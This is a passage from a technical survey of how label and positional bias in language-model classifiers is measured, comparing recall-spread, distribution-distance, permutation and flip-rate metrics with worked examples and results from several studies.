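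The same conflict arises whenever there are two classes of unequal size and the classifier makes errors. Predicted label shares match the true shares when the number of errors is the same in both directions, while recalls are equal when the error rate is the same for both classes. If A has nine times as many texts as B, equal numbers of errors mean that the error rate is nine times as high on B. With three or more classes, a classifier that makes errors can meet both standards, but only if no class has more than half of the texts and the errors happen to balance.

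TVD and CKLD can miss label bias. If 90% of the examples are labelled A and the rest B, a classifier that ignores the text and picks A at random 90% of the time will match the label shares on average, so its TVD and CKLD will be 0 apart from chance variation. Yet it favours A regardless of the input, which is the definition of label bias, and its recalls of 0.90 for A and 0.10 for B show this. A classifier that picks each label at random half the time favours neither and has equal recalls, but its TVD is 0.40.

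Signal detection theory leads to the same conclusion about the classifiers in the table. The criterion c is 0 for the classifier with equal recalls and 0.80 towards A for the one with matching shares. With two classes, equal recalls are therefore the better test for a preference that doesn't depend on the text, provided neither class is harder to recognise.

### Choi and colleagues' case against recall

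Choi and colleagues argue the opposite for multiple-choice questions. They point out that RStd and RSD don't reflect how often each letter is correct, and they tested the consequences on artificial four-option questions. In one version, A was correct for 55% of questions and each other letter for 15%. A simulated model answered half of the questions correctly and guessed on the rest, and they varied how often it guessed A.

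Choi and colleagues expected a good measure of bias to be lowest when the model guessed A 55% of the time. But RSD was lowest when the model guessed A 25% of the time, whatever share of the questions had A as the correct answer. They conclude that RStd and RSD can't measure this kind of bias when the correct answers are unevenly distributed. The values below follow from their setup.

| How the model guesses | Recall on A | Recall on B, C and D | Accuracy | RStd | CKLD |
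|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each letter 25% of the time | 0.625 | 0.625 | 62.5% | 0 | 0.046 |
| A 55%, each other letter 15% | 0.775 | 0.575 | 68.5% | 0.087 | 0 |
| Always A | 1.000 | 0.500 | 77.5% | 0.217 | 0.123 |

The test assumes that a model should guess each letter as often as that letter is the correct answer, which is the point in dispute. A model that picks A for 55% of its guesses prefers A when nothing in the question favours it. Choi and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that an unbiased model would choose uniformly when uncertain. The model in the first row does this, and its RStd is 0 but its CKLD is not. By that description, the behaviour they criticise in RStd and RSD is correct.

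The dispute matters less for their experiments with real models. On their three main benchmarks, each letter was correct for 19% to 28% of the questions, so guessing uniformly is nearly the same as guessing in proportion to how often each letter is correct.

Zheng and colleagues rejected raw counts because they can make even a perfect model look biased. TVD and CKLD avoid this problem by comparing the counts with the gold shares, so a perfect model scores 0. But they can still make an imperfect model look biased just because the correct answers are unevenly distributed. This is the only reason the uniform guesser in the table has a CKLD above 0.

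Balancing the test removes this difficulty. Zheng and colleagues counted predictions on 1,000 exam questions, with 250 correct answers at each letter. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, and had a TVD of 0.12. GPT-3.5 chose C most often, 32.3% of the time, and had a TVD of 0.08.

Recall-based measures such as RStd also have a weakness, because they ignore class size. If a model has the same recall on four classes and a recall of 0 on a fifth, its RStd divided by its mean recall is 0.50, even if the fifth class contains only one question.

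A nearly empty extra class may have affected one of Choi and colleagues' results, since they calculate RSD with the mean recall. When they had Mistral reason step by step about school science questions, its accuracy hardly changed (67.4% before, 66.6% after) and CKLD fell from 0.040 to 0.021, but RSD rose from 0.156 to 0.510. Such a class would produce a jump in RSD of about this size while leaving CKLD almost unaffected.

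### Which standard suits which purpose

For option letters, equal recall across labels is the more sensible standard, because the test writer chooses the position of the correct answer arbitrarily and learning to expect C doesn't teach a model anything about the subject. For real categories such as spam, taking label frequency into account can be reasonable because it reduces errors.

Label shares are the right measure for someone who only wants to know what share of the texts belongs to B. In the example with 90 A texts and 10 B texts, the classifier with five errors each way gives the correct figure of 10%, while the one with equal recalls gives 26%. Someone who has to find the individual B texts may prefer the classifier with equal recalls because it finds eight of them instead of five, although 18 of the 26 texts it labels B are A texts.

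A classifier whose predicted shares match the true shares on one dataset may not match them on another. Suppose the true share of B rises from 10% to 20% and the recalls of both classifiers stay the same. The classifier that matched the true share at 10% now predicts B 14.4% of the time, a rise of 4.4 points. The other predicts B 32% of the time, a rise of 6 points. Both understate the true increase of 10 points, and the one that matched at the start understates it more. A researcher who wants to measure change over time therefore needs the recalls even if the shares matched at the start.

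Guda and colleagues raise a different objection to both RStd and CKLD. Both measures use the options in a single order, so they can't show whether the model would give the same answer in another order. A model might favour A on history questions and D on chemistry questions. If these preferences balance, it could choose each letter as often as that letter is correct and have the same recall for each, even though the position of the options still influences its answers.

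## Measures based on reordering the answer options

Testing whether the order of the options influences a model's answers requires asking the same question with the options in several orders. Multiple-choice questions suit this test because the letters A, B, C and D mean nothing by themselves. If the option "heat" moves from A to C, a model that chose it for its content should now answer C. If the model answers A again, it has switched to a different option even though the question is the same.

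### Moving the correct answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects. They put every correct answer at A and measured accuracy, then did the same for B, C and D. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the models they tested.

| Position of the correct answers | LLaMA 30B | Falcon-Instruct 40B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, mixed | 53.1 | 51.5 | 67.2 |
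| All at A | 68.2 | 38.3 | 65.3 |
| All at B | 54.1 | 38.9 | 68.5 |
| All at C | 50.1 | 55.7 | 74.2 |
| All at D | 41.2 | 69.1 | 60.9 |

LLaMA's accuracy changed by 27 points between the version with all the correct answers at A and the version with them all at D, so it must have answered at least 27% of the questions differently in the two versions. Without learning anything new, LLaMA outperformed GPT-3.5 on the first version, where a model that always answered A would score 100%.

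Average accuracy over the four placements is 53.4% for LLaMA, 50.5% for Falcon and 67.2% for GPT-3.5, each within about one percentage point of the model's original accuracy. An ordinary test mixes the four placements, so gains at a favoured letter offset losses at the others and overall accuracy looks normal.

### Letter or position?

Option A is normally also the first option, so a model may overuse A because of the letter or because of the position. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with the letters assigned in random order and then with the letters removed, and the results suggested that the letter was the main cause. Position also mattered for some models. Without letters, the answers of LLaMA 30B and Falcon 40B were still clearly uneven, while those of LLaMA 13B were nearly even. Removing the letters also changes the task, because the open models no longer named an option. The researchers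 instead compared how probable the text of each option was, which usually lowered accuracy.

In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) kept the option letters and changed one thing at a time. Suppose the options are "trophy" and "suitcase".

| Layout | First line | Second line | Choice of a model that always takes the first line | Choice of a model that always takes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
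| Original | A. trophy | B. suitcase | trophy | trophy |
| Letters swapped | B. trophy | A. suitcase | trophy | suitcase |
| Lines swapped | B. suitcase | A. trophy | suitcase | trophy |

Two models from the same family behaved almost exactly like these two extremes on Winogrande, a set of sentences with a gap and two candidate words. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 changed its choice on 4.3% of the questions when the letters changed and on 96.6% when the lines changed, so it was choosing by position. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 88.7% and 3.8%, so it was choosing by letter. Both models were less than 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

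The stronger models in the experiment, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, were more sensitive to the order of the lines than to the letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. This result and the previous year's result for GPT-3.5 seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. RStd, the spread of recall across letters, shows whether the model's errors favour some letters overall. Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, including changes that cancel out across the test.

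In a more recent test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first option whatever symbol labelled it, which also points to position as the source of the bias. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that on legal questions with four options, the model chose the first option 9.2% of the time when the labels were Latin letters, 9.8% when they were Cyrillic letters and 9.0% when they were digits.

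### Two orderings: the fluctuation rate

The share of changed answers that Wei and colleagues counted is called the fluctuation rate. For N questions, it is

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{q=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ z_q(\text{forward}) \neq z_q(\text{reversed}) \right]$$

where z_q is the content the model chooses for question q, and the bracket counts 1 if the two choices differ and 0 otherwise. In the most common version, the letters stay in their usual places and the contents appear in reverse. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, this changed between 14.6% and 17.9% of the answers of the three stronger models and 68.1% of those of the smallest Llama 2.

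The fluctuation rate requires only two runs per question and no gold labels or probabilities. But two orderings can miss a strong bias. With five options, reversing the list leaves the middle option at C, so a model that always answers C has a fluctuation rate of 0. With four options, a model may give the same answer in the original and reversed orders but a different one in some of the other 22 orders.

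### All orderings: the Permutation Bias Metric

Guda and colleagues wanted a measure that covers every ordering and registers changes in confidence as well as changes of answer. Their Permutation Bias Metric (PBM) follows the probability of each option's content as the option moves around the list. For a question with K options, it is

$$\mathrm{PBM} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathrm{Var}_{\pi}\left[ P(o_j \mid \pi) \right]$$

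where o_j is the content of option j, π is an ordering, and the variance is taken over all K! orderings. The score for a test is the average over its questions. A model whose probabilities always follow the contents scores 0.

With two options there are only two orderings, which makes the metric easy to calculate by hand.

| P(correct option) when at A | P(correct option) when at B | PBM | Does the answer change? |
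|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.16 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.031 | no |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.0001 | yes |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | tie in both orders |

The model in the third row always answers A, but its PBM is about 300 times lower than that of the model in the second row, which gives the correct answer in both orders. BiasScore has the same weakness.

In the last row, a model that cannot tell the options apart gets a perfect score. When Guda and colleagues used the metric to train models to be less sensitive to order, they added a penalty for evenly spread probabilities, because a model could otherwise satisfy the metric by giving every option the same probability. One of their results shows that a low value can still be misleading. They trained a small Llama 3.2 model on telecommunications questions and tested it on science questions with eight options. Its PBM improved from 0.0046 to 0.0012,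 but its fluctuation rate rose from 65% to 99% and its accuracy dropped from 49% to 14%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

The metric also requires much more computation as options are added. Four options have 24 orderings, but eight have 40,320, so the researchers used at most 24 per question. The highest possible value falls as the number of options grows, from 0.25 for two options to 0.19 for four and 0.11 for eight.

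### Flip rate and positional skew

A single number for order effects combines how often the answers change with which letters the changing answers favour. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) shows how to separate them exactly.

One method is to ask each question once per rotation of its options, so that a question with four options appears in four orderings and each option stands once at each letter. In one such test, a question asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, answered A in all four orderings, choosing heat, then electrical, then solar, then light. A test that used only the original order, with heat at A, would have marked the answer correct.

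A question flips if any rotation of the answer options changes the content the model chooses, and the flip rate (FL) is the share of questions that flip. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to the flipped questions are spread across the letters. It is the standard deviation of the shares g_r, where g_r is the share of those answers that fall on letter r.

The two factors are connected to the letter shares in all answers, f_r, by a short argument. If a question doesn't flip, the model follows the same content through all K positions, so its answers fall once on each letter. Such questions contribute exactly 1/K to every letter's share. The overall share of letter r is therefore

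$$f_r = (1 - \mathrm{FL}) \, \frac{1}{K} + \mathrm{FL} \cdot g_r$$

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

$$f_r - \frac{1}{K} = \mathrm{FL} \left( g_r - \frac{1}{K} \right)$$

Every letter's deviation from an even share is thus its deviation among the flipping questions, multiplied by the flip rate. Both sets of shares have a mean of 1/K, so the same holds for their standard deviations:

$$\mathrm{SD}(f) = \mathrm{FL} \times \mathrm{SD}(g)$$

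The standard deviation of the letter shares equals the flip rate times the positional skew. Likewise, the TVD between the letter shares and an even split equals the flip rate times the same TVD computed on only the flipping questions.

Two very different models can therefore have almost the same standard deviation.

| | Many flips, mild lean | Few flips, strong lean |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
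| Letter shares among flipping questions | 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.90, 0.033, 0.033, 0.033 |
| Positional skew | 0.094 | 0.375 |
| Letter shares among all answers | 0.310, 0.250, 0.230, 0.210 | 0.315, 0.228, 0.228, 0.228 |
| Standard deviation of all letter shares | 0.0374 | 0.0375 |

For the first model, the squared deviations of the four shares from 0.25 are 0.0225, 0, 0.0025 and 0.01. Their mean is 0.00875, whose square root is 0.094, and multiplying by 0.40 gives 0.0374. The first model's answers depend on the order for 400 of 1,000 questions and the second model's for 100, so accuracy could differ between two orderings by up to 40 points for the first model and at most 10 for the second. Judged only by the letter shares among all answers, the two models would appear about equally biased.

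The identity holds only if every option appears at each position equally often. When Ok and colleagues instead drew four random orderings for each question, the standard deviation typically differed from the product by about 16%.

A flip rate alone isn't evidence of label bias in the sense of favouring certain labels. A model that picks one of the four letters uniformly at random each time flips on 98% of the questions, but its skew is 0 apart from chance. Conversely, if a model favours A on history questions and D on chemistry questions, the skew can be 0, but the flip rate still counts every question these preferences affect.

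If RStd is measured over all the rotations, it can similarly be split into the flip rate times the spread in the flipping questions' accuracy across the correct option's possible letters. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured both RStd and the flip rate on 1,140 MMLU questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an RStd of only 0.004, so its recall was almost the same at each letter, but 22.5% of its answers changed when the options were reordered.

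Their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 show that RStd can fall sharply while the flip rate barely changes. When the researchers asked the model to reason before answering, its RStd fell from 0.056 to 0.008 and its accuracy rose from 59.1% to 65.6%, but its flip rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%. The order of the options still influenced the answers to more than half of the questions, but RStd was low because the changes largely stopped favouring particular letters.

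Some flips occur because of the question itself. Hanna and Feng found that 78 of the 1,140 questions had options such as "all of the above", which change or lose their meaning when they move to the top of the list. Such questions are best left out of a reordering test.

### What the two factors showed in 41 models

Ok and colleagues measured both factors for 41 models with downloadable weights, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. For the main results, they took the letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer.

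The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95 across combinations of model and benchmark. The skew was only weakly related to accuracy, with a correlation of −0.33. A more accurate model should therefore change its answers less often, but accuracy is a much weaker predictor of how strongly the remaining changes favour certain letters.

Arithmetic explains part of the first correlation. A question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its K answers, so the flip rate can't exceed K times the error rate. At 95% accuracy with four options, at most 20% of the questions can flip. This limit is four times as loose as the one the error rate places on the TVD. It doesn't restrict the flip rate when accuracy is 75% or lower, and in that range the correlation was still −0.88. When the researchers calculated accuracy and the flip rate from separate sets of questions,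 the correlation was −0.94.

Uncertainty explains the flips better. When two options are nearly tied, a small effect of order is enough to change the answer. Flips were more common on questions where the two most likely options had similar probabilities in the original order. For a typical pairing of model and benchmark, a randomly chosen question that flipped had a smaller gap between these two probabilities than a randomly chosen stable question about 85% of the time. The pattern was somewhat weaker among questions that the model answered wrongly in every order.

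The skew, by contrast, behaved like a measure of label bias. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's general preference for the letters on 5% of the questions, then examined the flipping answers on the remaining questions. On four-option benchmarks, these answers were skewed toward the same letters as the estimated preference, with a typical similarity of 0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1. When they assigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters, the similarity was −0.10.

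Comparisons between models can go wrong if they use only the combined standard deviation. The researchers compared base models with versions trained further, for example to follow instructions. The standard deviation and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in about one in six of the pairs where both changed clearly. The further-trained versions usually flipped less, but sometimes their remaining flips were so much more one-sided that the standard deviation rose.

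Testing only the rotations underestimates how many answers depend on order, but it is good enough for comparing models. On the combinations that Ok and colleagues also ran in all 24 orderings, the average flip rate rose from 38% with four rotations to 47% with all 24, while the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same.

### Written reasoning and commercial models

First-token probabilities aren't always a good guide to a model's written answers, so the appendix to Ok and colleagues' paper repeats part of the analysis with chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model reason step by step before answering. On the combinations available for both methods, the rank correlation between skew and accuracy was −0.42 with written reasoning and −0.40 with first tokens. Differences in skew accounted for more of the differences in the combined score with written reasoning (30%) than with first tokens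 (21%), on a logarithmic scale, so measuring skew is still useful when the model reasons first.

Another difficulty is that commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt. Ok and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions with the answer options in each of the four rotations, then repeated the questions with the options in their original order.

| Model | Flip rate over four orderings | Answers that differ between two calls, same order | Answers that differ between two calls, different orders |
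|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Repeating the prompt unchanged altered 16.8% of GPT-6 Luna's answers, and reordering the options raised this by only 4.2 percentage points, so the model's flip rate of 34.2% overstates its sensitivity to order. For the other two models, reordering had no detectable effect beyond that of repetition. The flip rate is higher than the figures in the other two columns because four calls give an answer more chances to change than two. When a model's answers vary by themselves, its flip rate is hard to interpret without a repeated run for comparison. The researchers found no clear skew in any of the three models, although their test was cautious.

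### Labels that mean something

The test works for option letters because a letter can be separated from the content of its option. In sentiment classification, the label "positive" is itself the content, so it can't be given the meaning of "negative" without changing the question. Reordering can only change where "positive" stands in the list of allowed labels, which tests for a preference for a position. A model that labels every review positive gives the same answer in every order, so its flip rate is 0.

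In *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 6,400 entailment questions to JEV 1.13, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The three labels, Entailment, Neutral and Contradiction, were each correct for about a third of the questions, and each appeared equally often in each position. The model chose Neutral for 38.8% of the questions overall, and for between 37.2% and 39.6% depending on where Neutral was listed. Moving Neutral made little difference because the preference was for the label itself. In more than half of its 1,603 errors, the model chose Neutral.

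Reordering can still be informative for such tasks. Gao and colleagues also tested nine models on six tasks with graded labels, such as levels of toxicity, and put the labels in two random orders. The models gave the same label both times for only 58% to 78% of the texts. Yet random orders changed average accuracy by less than one point compared with the original order. Many of the label changes must have offset each other or replaced one wrong label with another.

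One way to recover the stronger test is to use arbitrary codes for the classes. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten commercial and open models rate 200 film reviews on a five-point scale. In one version of the prompt, 1 stood for "very negative" and 5 for "very positive"; the other reversed the scale. The demonstrations used the same codes as the instructions. After the researchers translated the digits back into classes, between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) of the reviews had different ratings in the two versions. When the models' answers could vary at random, reversing the scale had a clearly larger effect than repeating the prompt for six of the ten models.

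Digits are less neutral than option letters. People usually give high numbers to good things, so reversing the scale may change a model's answers because the scale is unfamiliar, even if the model favors no digit. Words make this problem much worse. In a separate experiment based on Qwen3-8B, replacing digits with natural-language labels raised the share of changed answers by 59.5 percentage points, while accuracy changed by only 1.3. This is likely because the model kept using the words in their ordinary sense when the prompt reversed their meanings. Those answers would count as flips, even though following the ordinary meaning of "positive" isn't really a bias.

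Even when the codes are perfectly neutral, reordering the answer options cannot reveal a bias toward a class itself. If a model is biased toward the class "hateful" rather than the code that stands for it, it will choose whichever code is assigned to "hateful", exactly as it would if the tweets really were hateful. Detecting this bias requires a content-free input, or gold labels that show the direction of the errors.

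## What measuring 279 tasks showed about bias and performance

With gold labels, researchers can measure a preference for a class as well as for a letter. Reif and Schwartz did so for ten models, calculating F1, RSD and BiasScore on 279 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. They selected tasks with a fixed set of labels and at least 300 test examples. The largest groups are sentiment analysis (39 tasks), text categorisation (30) and toxic language detection (25), and more than a quarter of the tasks use the labels "yes" and "no".

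Reif and Schwartz tested five models from 2023: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral with 7 billion, and Falcon with 7 and 40 billion. They tested each as a base model, trained only to continue text, and in an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions. Each prompt contained the task's instruction and 0 to 16 demonstrations. They used up to 1,000 test examples per task, 264,176 in total, and averaged the results over two or three sets of demonstrations. All the tasks were in English. Each task had only one instruction, so the study doesn't show how much the wording of the instruction matters.

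### How biased the models were

With zero or two demonstrations, every Llama 2 model had an average RSD of at least 0.6, and the base models averaged around 0.9. On a task with two equal classes, an RSD of 0.6 at 60% accuracy means recalls of 0.96 and 0.24. An RSD of 0.9 at 50% accuracy means recalls of 0.95 and 0.05, so the model gives almost every text the same label.

Eight demonstrations brought RSD down to about 0.4, and adding more made little difference. In a separate experiment with eight demonstrations, the two instruction-tuned Llama 2 models averaged close to that, at 0.42 and 0.40, but the base models averaged 0.69 and 0.55.

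BiasScore reached 0.25 without demonstrations. For the best model and setting, it was about 0.05, close to what sampling noise alone would produce with 32 examples. Reif and Schwartz take a low BiasScore with a high RSD as a sign of a slight but persistent preference.

The paper concludes that on most tasks the models succeed mainly on certain classes and consistently fail on others. A high average RSD doesn't establish this, because a few extreme values can raise the average a lot. If 90% of the examples in a task belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class has an RSD of 0.71, but one that always predicts the rare class has an RSD of 6.4. If 20 of the 279 tasks had this split, switching from the common label to the rare one on those tasks would raise the average by 0.4. The share of tasks with an RSD above some threshold would be better evidence.

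### Why the two measures diverged

Larger and instruction-tuned models performed better and had a lower RSD, but their BiasScore was often higher. The following averages come from the separate experiment, all with eight demonstrations.

| Model | F1 | RSD | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.470 | 0.690 | 0.077 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 0.571 | 0.417 | 0.141 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.540 | 0.546 | 0.088 |
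| Llama 2 13B, tuned | 0.592 | 0.397 | 0.134 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.601 | 0.432 | 0.064 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.607 | 0.389 | 0.085 |

Instruction tuning lowered RSD and raised BiasScore in all three pairs. Model size had a less consistent effect. Going from the smaller to the larger Llama raised BiasScore slightly in the base models but lowered it slightly in the tuned ones.

Reif and Schwartz infer that the larger and tuned models became more confident on some classes but not on others. The models could be more confidently right on the classes they are biased toward, more confidently wrong on the rest, or both. Reif and Schwartz take this as a sign that subtler forms of bias remain after instruction tuning and scaling.

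A general rise in confidence could produce the same pattern without changing any answers. For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.60 on "yes" items and 0.48 on "no" items, for a BiasScore of 0.04. If training multiplies all its log-odds by five, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.40, and BiasScore rises to 0.14. The model still labels every item correctly, so F1 and RSD stay the same, and its lean toward "yes" is no larger relative to the evidence.

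As a model's probabilities approach 0 and 1, BiasScore levels off at the value one would get from the answers alone, which for two labels is half the gap between the recalls. When the model is less confident, BiasScore can be low even if the answers are very one-sided. The averages in the table fit this explanation, since RSD is nine times as high as BiasScore for the base 7B Llama but only three times as high for the tuned one.

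Other studies confirm that instruction tuning makes models more confident than their accuracy justifies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six newer open models on exam questions. Tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points.

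*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares the base model Pythia with Dolly, an instruction-tuned version of Pythia. On four-option questions, the average entropy of the answer probabilities was 1.32 for Pythia and 0.92 for Dolly. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability across the options, and its maximum for four options is 1.39. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, an average entropy of 1.32 limits BiasScore to about 0.18 on balanced data, no matter how strongly the model's answers favour one letter. At 0.92, the limit is 0.48.

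The rise in BiasScore is therefore weak evidence that instruction tuning strengthened the models' preferences. One could test whether it did by comparing the log-odds before and after tuning, or by rescaling both models' probabilities to the same overall confidence. The rise still matters to anyone who uses the probabilities directly, for example by averaging them to estimate how common a label is.

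Part of the fall in RSD came from the tuned models' higher accuracy, because RSD divides by accuracy. If accuracy rose in the same proportion as F1, that alone would have lowered the 7B Llama's RSD from 0.69 to 0.57. It actually fell to 0.42, so the recalls probably became more even too. But some of the improvement may come from exposure to the test tasks. Meta first tuned the Llama 2 chat models on a collection called Flan, and about a fifth of Flan comes from Super-NaturalInstructions.

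### Choosing demonstrations by bias or by performance

Reif and Schwartz tested whether a low BiasScore could be used to choose good demonstrations. For each task, they tried five sets of eight demonstrations and selected one set by each of several criteria. They then averaged the results over all tasks. These are the values for the base 7B Llama.

| Set selected for each task | F1 | RSD | BiasScore |
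|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 0.470 | 0.690 | 0.077 |
| Highest F1 | 0.565 | 0.384 | 0.068 |
| Lowest F1 | 0.355 | 1.083 | 0.071 |
| Lowest RSD | 0.553 | 0.350 | 0.066 |
| Highest RSD | 0.358 | 1.102 | 0.069 |
| Lowest BiasScore | 0.457 | 0.755 | 0.024 |
| Highest BiasScore | 0.436 | 0.781 | 0.119 |

Selecting the demonstration set with the lowest RSD raised F1 from 0.470 to 0.553, almost as much as selecting the set with the highest F1. Selecting the set with the lowest BiasScore gave an F1 of 0.457 and an RSD of 0.755, both worse than average. The sets with the highest BiasScore did only slightly worse than those with the lowest. For this model, BiasScore is therefore almost no help in predicting which demonstrations lead to balanced or accurate answers.

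A likely reason is that some demonstrations bring the model's probabilities close to an even split for every text, which lowers BiasScore even if the same label always comes out slightly ahead. Noise also plays a part, because the lowest of five scores, each from 32 examples, is partly low by chance. But noise alone would make the selection random and leave RSD near its average of 0.69.

Reif and Schwartz describe the trends in their other models as similar, but on this point most of them differ from the 7B Llama.

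| Model | Average F1 | F1 with lowest BiasScore | F1 with lowest RSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.470 | 0.457 | 0.553 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.540 | 0.592 | 0.605 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.601 | 0.579 | 0.680 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 0.571 | 0.614 | 0.619 |
| Llama 2 13B, tuned | 0.592 | 0.632 | 0.643 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.607 | 0.653 | 0.663 |

BiasScore was nearly as good a guide as RSD for all three tuned models, and it failed only for two of the base models. This would make sense if BiasScore reflects the answers more closely when a model's probabilities are further from an even split. Tuning isn't necessary for this, though, since BiasScore also worked for the base 13B Llama.

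These gains are upper limits for RSD and F1, because Reif and Schwartz selected the sets by their results on the test examples. Someone choosing a prompt in practice would have to estimate both metrics from a smaller annotated sample.

### Can performance stand in for bias?

Reif and Schwartz also report that performance and bias were negatively correlated, at −0.74 for RSD and −0.30 for BiasScore. When these models classified badly, the prompt had often made them favour some labels. The RSD correlation seems to support relying on performance to judge bias, as does the previous experiment, where choosing demonstrations by F1 alone gave an RSD of 0.384, close to the lowest available value of 0.350. F1 was a good guide to RSD when comparing prompts on one model and task.

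F1 is a much weaker guide to bias in an individual case. Its correlation with RSD is −0.74, so knowing F1 reduces the standard deviation of the possible RSD values by only a third. For BiasScore, the reduction is 5%.

Part of the correlation with RSD also comes from dividing by accuracy. With two equal classes, if accuracy and the gap between the recalls vary independently, the correlation on a logarithmic scale is

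$$\mathrm{corr}(\ln \mathrm{RSD}, \ln \mathrm{acc}) = -\frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_g^2}}$$

where σ_a and σ_g are the standard deviations of the logarithms of the accuracy and the gap. If both vary by the same proportion, the result is −0.71, almost the value that Reif and Schwartz found. If the gap varies three times as much, which is more realistic because gaps can be anywhere from near 0 to near 1, the result is −0.32. The performance measure adds to the overlap. An F1 score averaged over the labels falls when a model neglects one of them, so it already includes some of what RSD measures.

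The link between bias and accuracy isn't purely arithmetical, however. Ok and colleagues measured how unevenly the answers of 41 open models fell across the option letters, without using gold labels or dividing by accuracy. This unevenness still had a rank correlation of −0.76 with accuracy when they measured accuracy on different questions. But of the two factors behind the unevenness, only the flip rate followed accuracy closely, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how strongly it prefers a particular letter.

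Performance can therefore help predict how much a label preference hurts results on a given test, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the preference itself, especially when the model will later classify harder texts.

### Interchangeable labels and unbalanced demonstrations

Labels such as "positive" and "toxic" have meanings that could bias a model toward them. Reif and Schwartz looked separately at the 18 tasks with interchangeable labels, such as "A" and "B", which were either multiple-choice questions or choices between two continuations of a text. In most settings the models were less biased on these tasks than on the full set, particularly with few or no demonstrations. But RSD was still fairly high, and tuned models with eight or more demonstrations were often more biased on these tasks than on the others.

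The bias therefore doesn't come only from the meaning of the labels. Difficult classes are also a less likely explanation for the high RSD on these tasks, since option letters shouldn't differ in difficulty. But with only 18 tasks, the comparison may partly reflect other differences, such as how hard the questions are overall.

To test the effect of unbalanced demonstrations, Reif and Schwartz used 197 two-label tasks and varied how many of the eight demonstrations had the more common label. Neither bias nor performance changed much until seven or all eight had that label. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that GPT-3 tended to repeat the label that occurred most often in the prompt.

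The two results may be compatible, because RSD and BiasScore ignore the direction of a bias and Reif and Schwartz averaged over prompts that favoured either label. Suppose a model leans towards "yes" by 1.0 in log-odds when the demonstrations are balanced, and an unbalanced set moves it by 0.5 towards the more common label. The lean is then 1.5 with mostly "yes" demonstrations and 0.5 with mostly "no" demonstrations. The average is still 1.0, even though the imbalance changed the lean both times. The averaged result shows that moderate imbalance doesn't make models more biased on average, but it may still affect bias on a particular task.

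### Baseline bias in newer open models

Before applying any correction, Bhatt and Ivanova measured how often 12 later models chose each answer. All 12 leaned moderately towards "No" on yes–no questions about arithmetic, short stories, properties of objects and everyday situations. They strongly favoured "1" in the entailment tasks and used the letters A to D fairly evenly on exam questions.

Bhatt and Ivanova's description of the task gives 1 as the code for entailment, but the prompt they printed defines 0 as entailment, 1 as neutral and 2 as contradiction. The models were given the prompt's definitions, so they leaned towards "neutral" or the digit 1, not entailment.

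Simple repetition of the demonstrations' answers can't explain these preferences. The two demonstrations in the entailment prompt had the answers 0 and 2, but the models favoured the only code that neither used. The yes–no prompts ended with a "Yes" demonstration, yet the models leaned towards "No".

Bhatt and Ivanova give exact figures for the two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The table shows these figures averaged over the datasets of each type, including the TVD between the model's answers and an even split.

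| Type of question | Base: accuracy | Base: TVD | Tuned: accuracy | Tuned: TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes–no (4 datasets) | 69.5% | 0.28 | 81.7% | 0.11 |
| Entailment (2 datasets) | 49.1% | 0.33 | 56.6% | 0.26 |
| Exam, A to D (4 datasets) | 60.7% | 0.10 | 64.6% | 0.05 |

The tuned version was more accurate and had a lower TVD on each of the ten datasets. This agrees with Reif and Schwartz, who found a lower RSD after instruction tuning. Both TVD and RSD depend only on the answers.

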